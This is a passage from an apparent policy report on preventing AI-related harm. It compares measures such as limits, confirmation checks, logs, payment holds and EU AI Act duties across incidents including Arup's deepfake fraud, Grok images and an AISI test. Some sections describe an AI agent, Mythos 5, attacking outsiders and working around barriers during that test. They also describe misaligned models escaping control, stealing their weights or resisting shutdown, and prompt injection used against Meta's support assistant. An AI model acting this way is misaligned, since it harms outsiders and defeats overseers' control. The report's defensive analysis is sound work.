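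Allmendinger and colleagues also tried to identify the organisation that had provided each AI system and the one that had deployed it. They coded vague descriptions such as "scammers" as unknown. They recorded a lone person's private misuse as personal use, because EU law doesn't treat private users as deployers. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents (45%), the reports named neither a provider nor a deployer.

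Reporters' inability to find out which tool was used probably explains much of the 45%, but the count alone can't show how much. People can't tell which program made a cloned voice they hear on the phone, though they do know which chatbot gave them a dangerous answer. Hoffmann had a similar difficulty. Reporters may also stop asking whose technology criminals used once they have a story about the criminals, so the developer escapes attention. A better test would take misuse incidents in which the tool is known and check whether the reports discuss its design, as many did for Grok.

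The study mainly examined what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to such disclosures. They counted an incident as missed if the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies missed 50% of the matched incidents overall, 33% of system failures, and 42% of cases of fraud, scams and manipulation.

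Allmendinger and colleagues had expected companies to disclose fraud more often, because they thought fraud should pose a financial risk to the companies. But in most of these cases, a user or an outsider had misused the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. When companies had not disclosed the risk of fraud before an incident, they added it afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all types of risk. The researchers think companies start to disclose a risk once somebody puts pressure on them.

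These figures don't show that the misuse label itself makes companies overlook a risk. The scheme classifies both fraud and incidents involving disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale as misuse, but companies missed fraud less often than the average incident and missed 97% of the second group. This wide gap within misuse suggests that who bears the harm matters more than whether somebody intended it. Misuse also makes up only 8% of the matched incidents, because so many other misuse incidents name no company.

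In its annual report of January 2026, Meta warned of attacks and faults together, listing "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" (prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads). Listing both kinds of risk together evidently doesn't close the gap they share, since attackers began taking over Instagram accounts through the support assistant less than three months later.

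Lists of recommended measures give somewhat better support for the claim that labels steer attention. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, and suggests measures for each. Those for intentional harm include know-your-customer checks, which verify users' identities, and stronger security for models. Those for unintentional harm are better accountability and analysis of what caused past incidents. But Meta needed to analyse causes after an attack, as Cruise did after a crash. Chin doesn't restrict a measure to one list, and the other six dimensions add more measures, but a planner who looked only under "intentional" would not find incident analysis.

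Companies' behaviour is evidence against the claim that labels hide useful measures. X and OpenAI publicly blamed users but still changed their products, so labels may affect what people say and write down more than what engineers do. The claim is plausible, but it has the weakest support of the four.

### What the six incidents have in common

The table compares the incidents that have a matrix or a list of factors in earlier sections. "Yes" means a measure of this kind would probably have prevented most of the harm, and "partly" means it would have reduced the harm or made it less likely. "Later" means it would have protected only people whom the same weakness might harm after the incident. The Cruise entries refer to the dragging, not the two impacts. The ratings are judgements, since many of the factors behind them are inferred.

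| Intervention point | Arup | Grok | Meta | ChatGPT | Cruise | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a system or one employee can do alone | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation before an irreversible act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logs that investigators can obtain | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later |
| Fast detection and reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Later | Yes |
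| Recovery | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Identity checks on users | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Deterrence | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Training a system to be more accurate | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Limits and confirmation have the most consistent results. Both apply when a request turns into an act that affects somebody else, such as a payment, a published picture or a car's movement, and that act does the same damage no matter who wanted it.

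Logs appear to help in all of the incidents, though not the person already harmed. Fast detection helps when harm builds up over time, as it did over a week at Arup and about six weeks at Meta. It could not have helped the woman under the Cruise car, because she was dragged within seconds.

The ChatGPT case fits the pattern worst. According to the parents' complaint, the harm built up over months of conversation, so there was no single act by the chatbot for anyone to confirm. Limits, alerts and age checks might have helped, but the evidence is disputed.

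The last three rows divide roughly by intent. Better training would have helped Cruise's software classify the collision, which deterrence could not have done. But better training would not have protected Arup, because no AI system belonging to the firm made an error.

The email check that Meta lacked is a shared intervention point because it would have tested the link between a request and its target. Checks on who the user is generally aren't shared. For example, checking a passport when somebody opens an account does nothing to prevent that person's later mistakes.

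#### The same kind of measure, or the same measure?

The table has a weakness as evidence for shared causes. Calling a chief financial officer and having an operator look under a car are both forms of confirmation, but different companies would buy them for different purposes, so giving them the same name saves no money. A shared intervention point is useful to a planner only if one measure in one system works against both kinds of harm.

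To test this, an analyst can imagine the opposite version of each incident. Arup's call-back, Meta's email check and a filter on Grok's finished pictures all pass, as the earlier sections explained. The others do too:

- **Cruise:** A car that stays still after hitting a person protects someone whom an attacker pushed into its path as well as someone whom a careless driver knocked there.
- **The AISI test:** A network that reaches only approved sites holds back an agent that attacks outsiders on its own initiative. It also holds back one that a dishonest tester has told to attack them, provided that the tester can't change the network.
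- **ChatGPT:** A separate program that checks every reply could catch a harmful one whether the user had evaded the safeguards or the safeguards had weakened during a long conversation.

Each of the six incidents has at least one shared intervention point, so such points exist in very different systems. We can't infer how common they are, because six well-documented incidents are not a random sample.

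Allmendinger and colleagues released data that record whether somebody had misused the system separately from whether a person stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. An analyst could use the data to check how often deliberate and unintended harms each occurred with nobody in between. This comparison wouldn't prove that human review reduces harm. Most chatbot answers reach users without review and do no damage, so the analyst would also need to know how often reviewed and unreviewed systems cause no incident.

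### A payment check designed for mistakes

British banking provides a real example of one measure that acts on both kinds of harm. Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they don't match. According to *Pay.UK discusses the evolution of Confirmation of Payee with tell.money*, the service was originally meant to catch payments accidentally sent to the wrong account, but it also proved useful against fraud after its introduction in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* credits it with helping to prevent both fraud and misdirected payments.

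The evidence that the service works is stronger for mistakes than for fraud. The regulator found that it had reduced accidental misdirected payments and prevented an even larger increase in scams, according to the trade publication Vixio. Scams still rose, so the benefit against fraud depends on an estimate of how much more they would have risen without the service. The organisations that praise the service are also responsible for it. But the difference makes sense, because a thief can tell a victim to ignore the warning or open an account under a convincing name, whereas nobody is trying to defeat the check when a payer mistypes a digit. The check would also catch many cases in which an AI assistant enters the wrong account number.

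Shared measures can also have drawbacks. In *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, Chua, Parkin and colleagues worked through a case in which a thief poses as a chief executive by email. Requiring extra authorisation for every transfer might reduce such fraud, but staff would take longer to process each transaction. Filters that block forged emails might make staff less careful about the ones that get through. Chua and colleagues reasoned from constructed cases and did not measure these effects, so the harms they list are most useful as things to check. A planner who counts a measure's benefits against both fraud and error should also count the delay to every honest payment.

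### How often offenders switch

Displacement, where a blocked offender shifts to a different crime or a different way of committing it, is the main reason to expect a shared measure to do less against attackers than against faults. Criminologists have studied it for decades. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) includes changes of method, target, place, time, offence and offender. A thief blocked by Meta's repair could change target by trying another social network, or change method by sending account holders a fake login page.

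Guerette and Bowers (2009) give the fullest figures in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit instead of trying to change offenders. They also looked for diffusion of benefits, where crime falls in places or among targets that the measure did not cover. The table, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, shows how many times researchers looked for each kind of change and how often they found it.

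| Type of change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations that found signs of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere, so a company can't use it to estimate how many blocked thieves will come back. In the 13 studies where researchers could compare displacement between places with the overall effect, the measures still reduced crime on average. The reviewers also had to make judgements. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that they recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the percentages as a general guide.

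These results probably make online attackers look less adaptable than they are. Nearly half of the examinations looked for crime moving between places, which matters little online. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that people who commit crimes for money are more likely to look for new targets than people who act out of emotion, and that offenders prefer familiar places and methods. That preference probably limits online attackers less, because every company's login page is equally easy to reach and many work in much the same way. The centre also warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to internet fraud, so some of the displacement that studies of street crime failed to find may be online, where AI misuse occurs.

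Thieves who want money don't always switch to another crime when one is blocked. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to other likely crimes. Offenders need time to learn a new method, and some give up.

In the invented example of wrongful payments, the imperfect phone check also prevents errors, so it is still worth its cost unless more than a third of the blocked fraudsters find another way to steal the same amount. That advantage disappears with an AI agent that searches for ways around a barrier, as Mythos 5 did.

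### Blame and deterrence

Planners who ignored intent completely would lose criminal law and deterrence as tools. They can avoid this by first listing measures for the whole incident and then asking which ones depend on intent. Better logs would also make intent easier to establish, as the replays of the AISI incident showed for an AI agent.

Governments can also give companies an incentive to prevent harm without proving intent, as Britain does with its rule that banks must refund scam victims. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, an independent evaluation estimated that the rule had reduced losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The banks and payment firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds had made them act. The evaluators estimated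 a short-term net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs.

The rule uses intent to decide who gets a refund, but not which firm must pay. A regulator could likewise charge AI companies for certain failures, whether an attacker or a fault caused them, although companies would then sometimes pay for failures they could not have prevented.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for keeping intent

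The most serious challenge comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who already group risks by the measures they require and still find intent useful. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Dafoe, who had earlier argued for looking at structure, is a co-author.

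| Area | What happens | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm that its developer doesn't want | Restrict access to dangerous abilities, monitor use, prevent theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that its developer doesn't want | Train it under better oversight, then monitor and limit what it can do |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it | Test it, check its actions, release it in stages |
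| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | New norms and institutions |

They separate misuse from misalignment because measures against a hostile person differ greatly from measures against a hostile AI system. For example, a developer can refuse to serve a suspicious user, whereas it can retrain a hostile model. They treat mistakes separately because a mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well for AI as it does for people. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm.

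This is a good argument for using intent at some stage. But Shah and colleagues also write that their four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned system might get a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. In such cases, they recommend drawing on the measures for both misuse and misalignment.

Monitoring and access limits appear under both misuse and misalignment, but "access limit" means something different in each. Against misuse, it restricts which people may use a dangerous ability, whereas against misalignment it restricts which files and tools the system can reach. Vetting customers would not have stopped Mythos 5, which was working for a government institute. Limiting what the system can reach is more widely useful, because it also restricts what a malicious user can make the system do.

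A team that sets mistakes aside and thinks only about adversaries may also undervalue checks on each action and gradual release. The plan presents these as remedies for mistakes, but they would also limit the damage from a malicious user or a misaligned model. Misalignment can also be hard to distinguish from mistakes. When asked, Mythos 5 often recognised that its attack would harm real people, yet it also wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. Shah and colleagues would probably call this misalignment, because they define knowledge so broadly that a flaw in the model or its training can be enough. A tester who has to close the network connection doesn't need to decide whether the attack was misalignment or a mistake.

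### Do the shared points carry over to catastrophes?

Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. An analyst drawing up a Haddon matrix for such a harm would have to infer every entry, because there would be no timeline to work from. The post-event row might also be nearly empty. A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model the way a bank can sometimes freeze stolen money, and people may be unable to regain control of an AI system that resists being shut down.

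How much harm can still be prevented after the event depends on how fast the catastrophe unfolds. Chin treats the release of a biological agent as the event and mass injury as its consequence. If the disease takes weeks to spread, early detection and treatment could still save many people, equally well after a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident. In a faster disaster, logs and quick reporting would help mainly before the event, by letting developers learn from near misses such as the AISI test.

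Even before the event, a measure that works well against everyday harm may be far too weak against catastrophic harm. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of fraud attempts. A company that faces 100 attempts can expect five losses instead of 100, which is an excellent result. If each successful attempt would cause a catastrophe, the same safeguard would be almost useless, because the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is over 99%. Measures aimed specifically at determined attackers, such as vetting the people who may use a dangerous ability, therefore become more important as the possible harm grows.

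Some shared measures remain valuable at this scale. Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can single-handedly access a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This would hinder a dishonest employee, an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, and a misaligned model that has persuaded an employee to help it escape.

Limits on what a system may do alone also carry over, but developers have to revise them as systems improve. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a systems-safety method, which looks for unsafe control actions and how they could arise, to derive the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the organisation has to detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can handle. AISI did neither when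 it kept the internet connection open for more capable models without reassessing it.

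## Choosing measures and deciding who should act

A completed matrix can contain dozens of possible measures when planners have enough money for only two or three. It also doesn't determine who should carry them out, which matters when a developer, a bank and a social network could each have prevented the same harm.

### Runyan's criteria

In 1998 Carol Runyan, an injury researcher at the University of North Carolina, added a third dimension to Haddon's grid, made up of criteria for comparing measures. She suggested seven:

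- Effectiveness: how well does the measure work in practice?
- Cost: how much does it cost, and who pays?
- Freedom: whose choices does it restrict?
- Equity: does it treat everyone alike, or give extra help to people at greater risk?
- Stigma: does it single people out in a way that shames them?
- Preferences: do the people affected want it?
- Feasibility: can anyone build it, get it approved and run it?

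One of her examples is house fires started by cigarettes. A town could pay firefighters to install smoke detectors in the homes of people who prove with tax records that they are poor, or a government could require cigarettes that go out by themselves. The detector programme would cost taxpayers money and might embarrass residents who have to show their records, while the cigarette requirement would restrict manufacturers. Two planning groups could agree on all these facts and still choose differently if one cares more about taxpayers and the other about manufacturers.

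Runyan advised planners to choose and weight their criteria before listing any measures, which makes it harder to adjust the weights to suit a favoured measure. They should judge feasibility last, because a measure that looks impossible may become possible once enough people want it.

Health researchers have since adapted her list. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, a plan for a study of drug overdoses, includes a timeline among its criteria. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool*, which covers decisions in health care, has a similar list that also includes the certainty of the evidence. Anyone choosing AI measures should consider this too, since there is little evidence for most of them.

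The entries in the table are judgements of how well three measures against deepfake payment fraud meet Runyan's criteria. The measures are the payment hold, the call-back, and a built-in block that stops image or voice software from imitating a real person without consent.

| Criterion | Block at the generator | Payment hold | Call-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Stops casual misuse, but thieves can switch software | Works if somebody notices the fraud in time | Would probably have stopped the Arup fraud |
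| Cost | Falls on the software company and its honest users | Falls on suppliers who wait for their money | Falls on the firm, as staff time |
| Freedom | Restricts satire and film-making as well as fraud | Delays people's use of their own money | Restricts almost nobody |
| Equity | Protects rich and poor victims alike | Hurts small suppliers most | Protects only firms that adopt it |
| Stigma | None | Some, if banks single out elderly customers | None, if it applies to every large request |
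| Preferences | Probably popular with people who fear imitation | Probably unpopular with businesses in a hurry | Some managers may resent a check on their orders |
| Feasibility | Nearly impossible to enforce on open-source software | British banks can already delay suspicious payments | A firm can start at once |

Runyan allowed planners to score each measure on every criterion, multiply the scores by the weights and add them up. But a useless measure can get a high total by doing well on the six criteria other than effectiveness. For example, a poster in the office lift about deepfakes would be cheap, fair, popular and easy to put up. Planners should therefore first estimate how much harm a measure would prevent, and drop it if the estimate is close to zero.

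### Estimating how much harm a measure prevents

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

share of harm prevented = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of the harm that passes through the point where the measure applies. Effectiveness is the share of that harm that the measure stops. Displacement is the share of the stopped harm that attackers then cause another way.

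Suppose a block covers 40% of the generators thieves use and stops 80% of attempts there (these figures are invented). It prevents 32% of the harm if no thieves switch tools, and 16% if half of those blocked do. A payment hold that covers 90% of transfers and stops half the thefts attempted through them prevents 45% if no thieves switch to another method. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumptions.

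| Assumptions | Block | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 32% | 45% |
| Half the thieves stopped by the block switch | 16% | 45% |
| Half the thieves stopped by either measure switch | 16% | 22.5% |
| Half the thieves stopped by the hold switch, but none stopped by the block | 32% | 22.5% |
| Half the thieves stopped by the block switch, and the hold saves only a seventh of the money it covers | 16% | 13% |

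The hold is better in the first three rows, but displacement can reverse the ranking. If nobody gets round the block, the hold becomes the worse choice once about 29% of the thieves it stops find another way to steal, for example by asking for payments too small for the bank to hold.

The effectiveness of the hold matters just as much. If half the blocked thieves switch software, the hold prevents less harm than the block once it saves less than about 18% of the money it covers. It could easily save that little, since the last row uses the earlier estimate for a 24-hour hold at Arup, which was one-seventh, or about 14%. With the three-sevenths estimated for a 72-hour hold, the measure would prevent 39% of the harm. To judge whether its hold is worthwhile, a bank therefore needs to know how quickly its customers notice fraud.

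Extending the block to every generator would stop thieves from switching to another one, but they could still send forged emails. If half of them did, the block would prevent 40% of the harm, less than the hold's 45%.

Coverage has to be measured as a share of losses rather than a share of tools. Suppose the 40% of generators with a block account for only 10% of the money stolen, because the most successful thieves buy software made for criminals. The block then prevents 4% of losses instead of 16%. The result also depends on which harm is counted. The FBI linked only about 1% of American losses from business email compromise to AI, so the block would prevent about 0.3% of all those losses even if nobody switched tools. The hold could still prevent 45% if it worked equally well against ordinary emails.

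If the block prevents 16% of the losses and the hold prevents 45% of the rest, together they prevent 54%, not 61%.

### Acting on models or on the whole system

Many current proposals for AI safety focus on the model itself, such as testing it, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who can obtain its weights. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University summarises the case for this approach. Measures at the training and release stages can reduce the risk from everything people later do with a model, including misuse. Some outputs are also harmful in themselves, so stopping the model from producing them may be most efficient. A single change by the developer covers every user of that model.

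The essay argues that policymakers rely on models far too much. It distinguishes harm, the damage people actually suffer, from hazard, the possibility of future harm. Total harm may hardly fall even if each company reduces the hazards in its own component, because harm often results from how components interact. The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died. After the levees broke, a new flood control system cost $14.5 billion, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

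The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends starting from a harm, mapping the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it, and only then deciding where to act. A Haddon matrix also starts from a harm, so the two methods work well together. The map adds the connections between organisations to the phases in the matrix.

Image-based sexual abuse is the essay's worked example. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from several kinds of company:

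- Model developers agreed to remove nude images from the training data of certain models and to test repeatedly for abusive output.
- Payment companies agreed to help detect businesses that produce or publish such images and to limit services to them.
- GitHub agreed to prohibit the sharing of software designed for making them.
- Microsoft agreed to a trial in which Bing would stop listing copies of images that victims had reported.

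The essay examines who should remove real abuse images from training data. A model developer has the money and can put conditions in its contracts, but the company that assembles the dataset decides what goes into it, and cleaning the dataset once removes the images from the training data of every model that later uses it. Neither company can tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. StopNCII and Take It Down are better placed to know, because they work with victims and keep databases for identifying reported images. Removing the images therefore requires at least two organisations, which need not include the model developer.

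This reasoning is sensible, but the essay does not measure whether the commitments reduced abuse, and voluntary promises did not prevent Grok from producing a large number of images just over a year later. Acting on the AI system would have worked well in Grok's case, because the images came from one company's system and a filter on its output would have covered nearly all of them. The essay itself says developers are well suited to filtering what their models produce.

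Who is better placed to act depends on how easily users can switch to another model. A developer can prevent most of the harm if its system produces most of it, but if thieves can choose from many similar voice generators, a bank or an employer can usually prevent more harm than the developer can.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Measures at the model may also cover less over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, pointed out that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required. As developers multiply, more of them will release models without safeguards, and users can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Restrictions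 also obstruct good uses. If a model refuses questions about viruses because the answers may help a terrorist, medical students can't get those answers either.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend complementing such restrictions with adaptation, which means reducing the harm that AI does without changing which abilities exist or who has them. In their account, a system is developed and spreads, then someone uses it, which leads to an initial harm and then a wider impact. Adaptation can interrupt the use, the initial harm or the wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret information.

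| Response | What it does | In the email example | Haddon's phase, if the event is the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | The company makes it harder to find staff contact details | Pre-event |
| Defence | Reduces the initial harm when somebody tries anyway | Opening sensitive files requires a colleague's approval | Pre-event or event |
| Remedy | Reduces the damage that follows | The company keeps false documents among the real ones, so a buyer can't rely on them | Post-event |

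Bernardi and colleagues split the time before the damage into avoidance and defence, at the moment somebody uses the AI system, whereas Haddon's pre-event phase covers the whole period. Their split helps in planning against attackers, because deterring an attempt and defeating one require different measures. It is harder to apply to accidents, where nobody makes an attempt. Bernardi and colleagues do include accidents, but they note that what counts as the initial harm is then more a matter of choice.

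Adaptation also leaves out most of the AI system column by design, so someone who used only avoidance, defence and remedy might not think of removing the support assistant's ability to reset passwords. Haddon's columns make that omission less likely.

The two schemes treat punishment in much the same way. A court sentences a thief after the event, but the threat of a sentence discourages future thefts. Bernardi and colleagues therefore class punishment as avoidance, and it belongs in the pre-event row of a matrix for future thefts.

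### Who should act in each phase

Lists of AI safety measures often don't make clear who is responsible for each one. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into governance, technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and transparency. They found that the documents used terms such as "red teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) for work done by different people with different methods. A planner who writes only "red teaming" in a matrix has not yet specified who should do it.

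The Knight First Amendment Institute essay borrows four criteria for allocating tasks to organisations from the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representation of the people affected, expertise, and capacity to do the work. For incident prevention, most of these criteria can be covered by asking who has the information, who has the means and who has an incentive. Few organisations have all three. In the table, a deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use.

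| Phase | Duty | Who should have it | What they may lack | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Test the system with careless and hostile requests | Developer | An incentive, if strangers bear the losses | Fines and outside testers |
| Pre-event | Decide what the system may do without approval | Deployer | Information about the model's weaknesses | Documents from the developer |
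| Pre-event | Check who opens accounts | Banks | An incentive, if another bank's customers bear the losses | A share of the refunds |
| Event | Halt a feature when abuse surges | Platform | An incentive, if the feature is popular | A threshold set in advance by a regulator |
| Event | Hold a large first payment to a new account | The payer's bank | Information about what persuaded the payer | A call to the payer |
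| Post-event | Freeze and trace stolen money | Banks and police | Information, until somebody reports the theft | Immediate reporting by the victim's company |
| Post-event | Establish what happened | Regulator | Information that the company holds | Direct access to logs |

#### Before the event

Developers can test thousands of requests before release, and one correction reaches every customer. But a developer that sells a model to a thousand firms can't know which of them will let it reset passwords. The deployer knows, so it should set limits on such actions. Meta was both developer and deployer, so it could have run the tests or set the limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly recommends that deployers deal with the harms of their own use, not every risk a model might pose.

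Deployers have more incentive to prevent a harm when they bear the loss themselves. Arup had strong reason to protect its own money, so it needed better controls more than a new law. Meta's account holders bore most of the loss from the takeovers but had no say in how the company built its recovery system. Regulators should concentrate on cases like Meta's.

#### During the event

Only a party that is already monitoring a feature can stop a surge of abuse quickly enough. Grok's image feature stayed open to everyone for about ten days, although X had the figures and the means to switch it off from the first day. Ofcom had still not reached a decision nine months later. A regulator can't stop a surge within days, but it can decide beforehand how large a surge obliges a platform to switch the feature off.

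In payment fraud, the bank can see that a large sum is going to a new account but doesn't know about the video call, while the employee knows about the call but not that the receiving account may belong to a thief. This is a good reason to have both a hold and a call-back, even though each would sometimes duplicate the other.

#### After the event

The first organisation to learn of a harm should have to report it, even if it can't repair the damage. Banks and police can trace money within hours, but only once the victim's company has told them. If the reporting organisation has reasons to play the harm down, as Cruise did, the regulator should receive its recordings automatically.

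People shown in fake sexual images often know about the images but can do almost nothing about them, because they can't search every website or make its owner respond. Platforms should therefore look for copies once somebody has reported an image. Regulators also need funding to do their part. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an estimate that a public body auditing advanced models could need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union.

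### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives companies some duties that apply whether or not a user means harm. It bases them on two definitions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider (usually the developer) describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour.

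Foreseeable misuse can lead to what this report calls either misuse or an accident. It covers both a thief who asks a support assistant for someone else's password link and an honest customer who relies on the assistant for advice it was never meant to give. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that carmakers already have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract forbids it. Under a similar standard, a developer could not excuse weak safeguards merely by prohibiting dangerous uses in its terms of use.

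The law can't require providers to prevent every harm they can foresee. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting their duties under the Act through an older principle of safety law, which is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A provider could then leave a small risk in place if removing it would cost far more than the added safety was worth.

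The Act's main rules on foreseeable misuse apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify the risks of the intended use, evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and consider what they learn after release. Providers must then adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step, which covers only intended use. Read by itself, the article therefore requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse but doesn't clearly require them to act on those risks.

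A recent amendment is much clearer about one kind of harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans nudification systems, requires a provider's safeguards to account for foreseeable misuse, including simple ways around them, and requires the provider to correct reported misuse. A user breaks the ban only by making the banned material on purpose. The amendment therefore judges users by their intent, but can hold providers responsible for misuse they should have foreseen.

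#### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, summarised in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, both deliberate and unintended, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

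Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. Those that follow the safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, agree to identify and analyse large-scale risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable, adopt safeguards, assign responsibility within the company and report serious incidents. Assigning responsibility is especially useful, because otherwise a company could have a thorough risk plan that no manager had to carry out.

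#### What applies now

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table's dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for a later deadline for older models, which comes from Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
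| Help staff to understand AI | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Meet the rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 for new models, 2027 for older ones |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated material | August 2026 for new systems, December 2026 for older ones |
| Avoid selling or using nudification systems | December 2026 |
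| Assess foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

In December 2026, the general duty to assess foreseeable misuse is therefore still a year away. Even then it probably won't cover a support assistant like Meta's, which doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk category. The labelling rule does little against fraud either, because thieves won't label their own deepfakes. Machine-readable marks are more promising because the software adds them automatically, but they only work if thieves use software from a company that obeys the law.

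Since August 2026, regulators have been able to enforce the rules already in force. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for those built into very large platforms, so it would oversee a system like Grok. National authorities handle most others. Fines for breaking the transparency or general-purpose AI rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, which gives it a strong incentive to comply if it thinks regulators are likely to act.

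### Would anyone still be answerable?

If five kinds of organisation share the work, each can blame another when something goes wrong. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found several examples in the AI Incident Database. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson responded that customers could adjust the tool to their own practice. *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, and its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that people had written the articles.

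But concentrating responsibility in one company doesn't solve the problem. In almost 45% of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. Those incidents should have been the easiest to pursue, but they made up only 33% of the 48 incidents for which the database recorded a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and lawmakers, not from anyone responsible.

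These figures depend on what journalists reported and what a few editors chose to record, so they can't show why some companies respond and others don't. But they make it doubtful that an obvious culprit is enough to get a response. Richards and colleagues found that in several cases where a large technology company had to respond, lawmakers or regulators had used existing trading or data laws.

The best reply to the objection is to give each party its own duties and full responsibility for them. A company can be fully responsible for calling back, and its bank for holding a suspicious payment. If both fail, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse. Victims shouldn't have to work out which of the two to pursue, and under Britain's refund rule they don't, because their own bank pays first.

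Each organisation also needs enough information to do its part. Under the amended AI Act, a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documents, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this instruction takes on all the duties of a provider without any right to the information it needs to fulfil them. It should therefore get that information in writing before it builds anything, or choose another supplier.

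## Measuring whether harm has fallen

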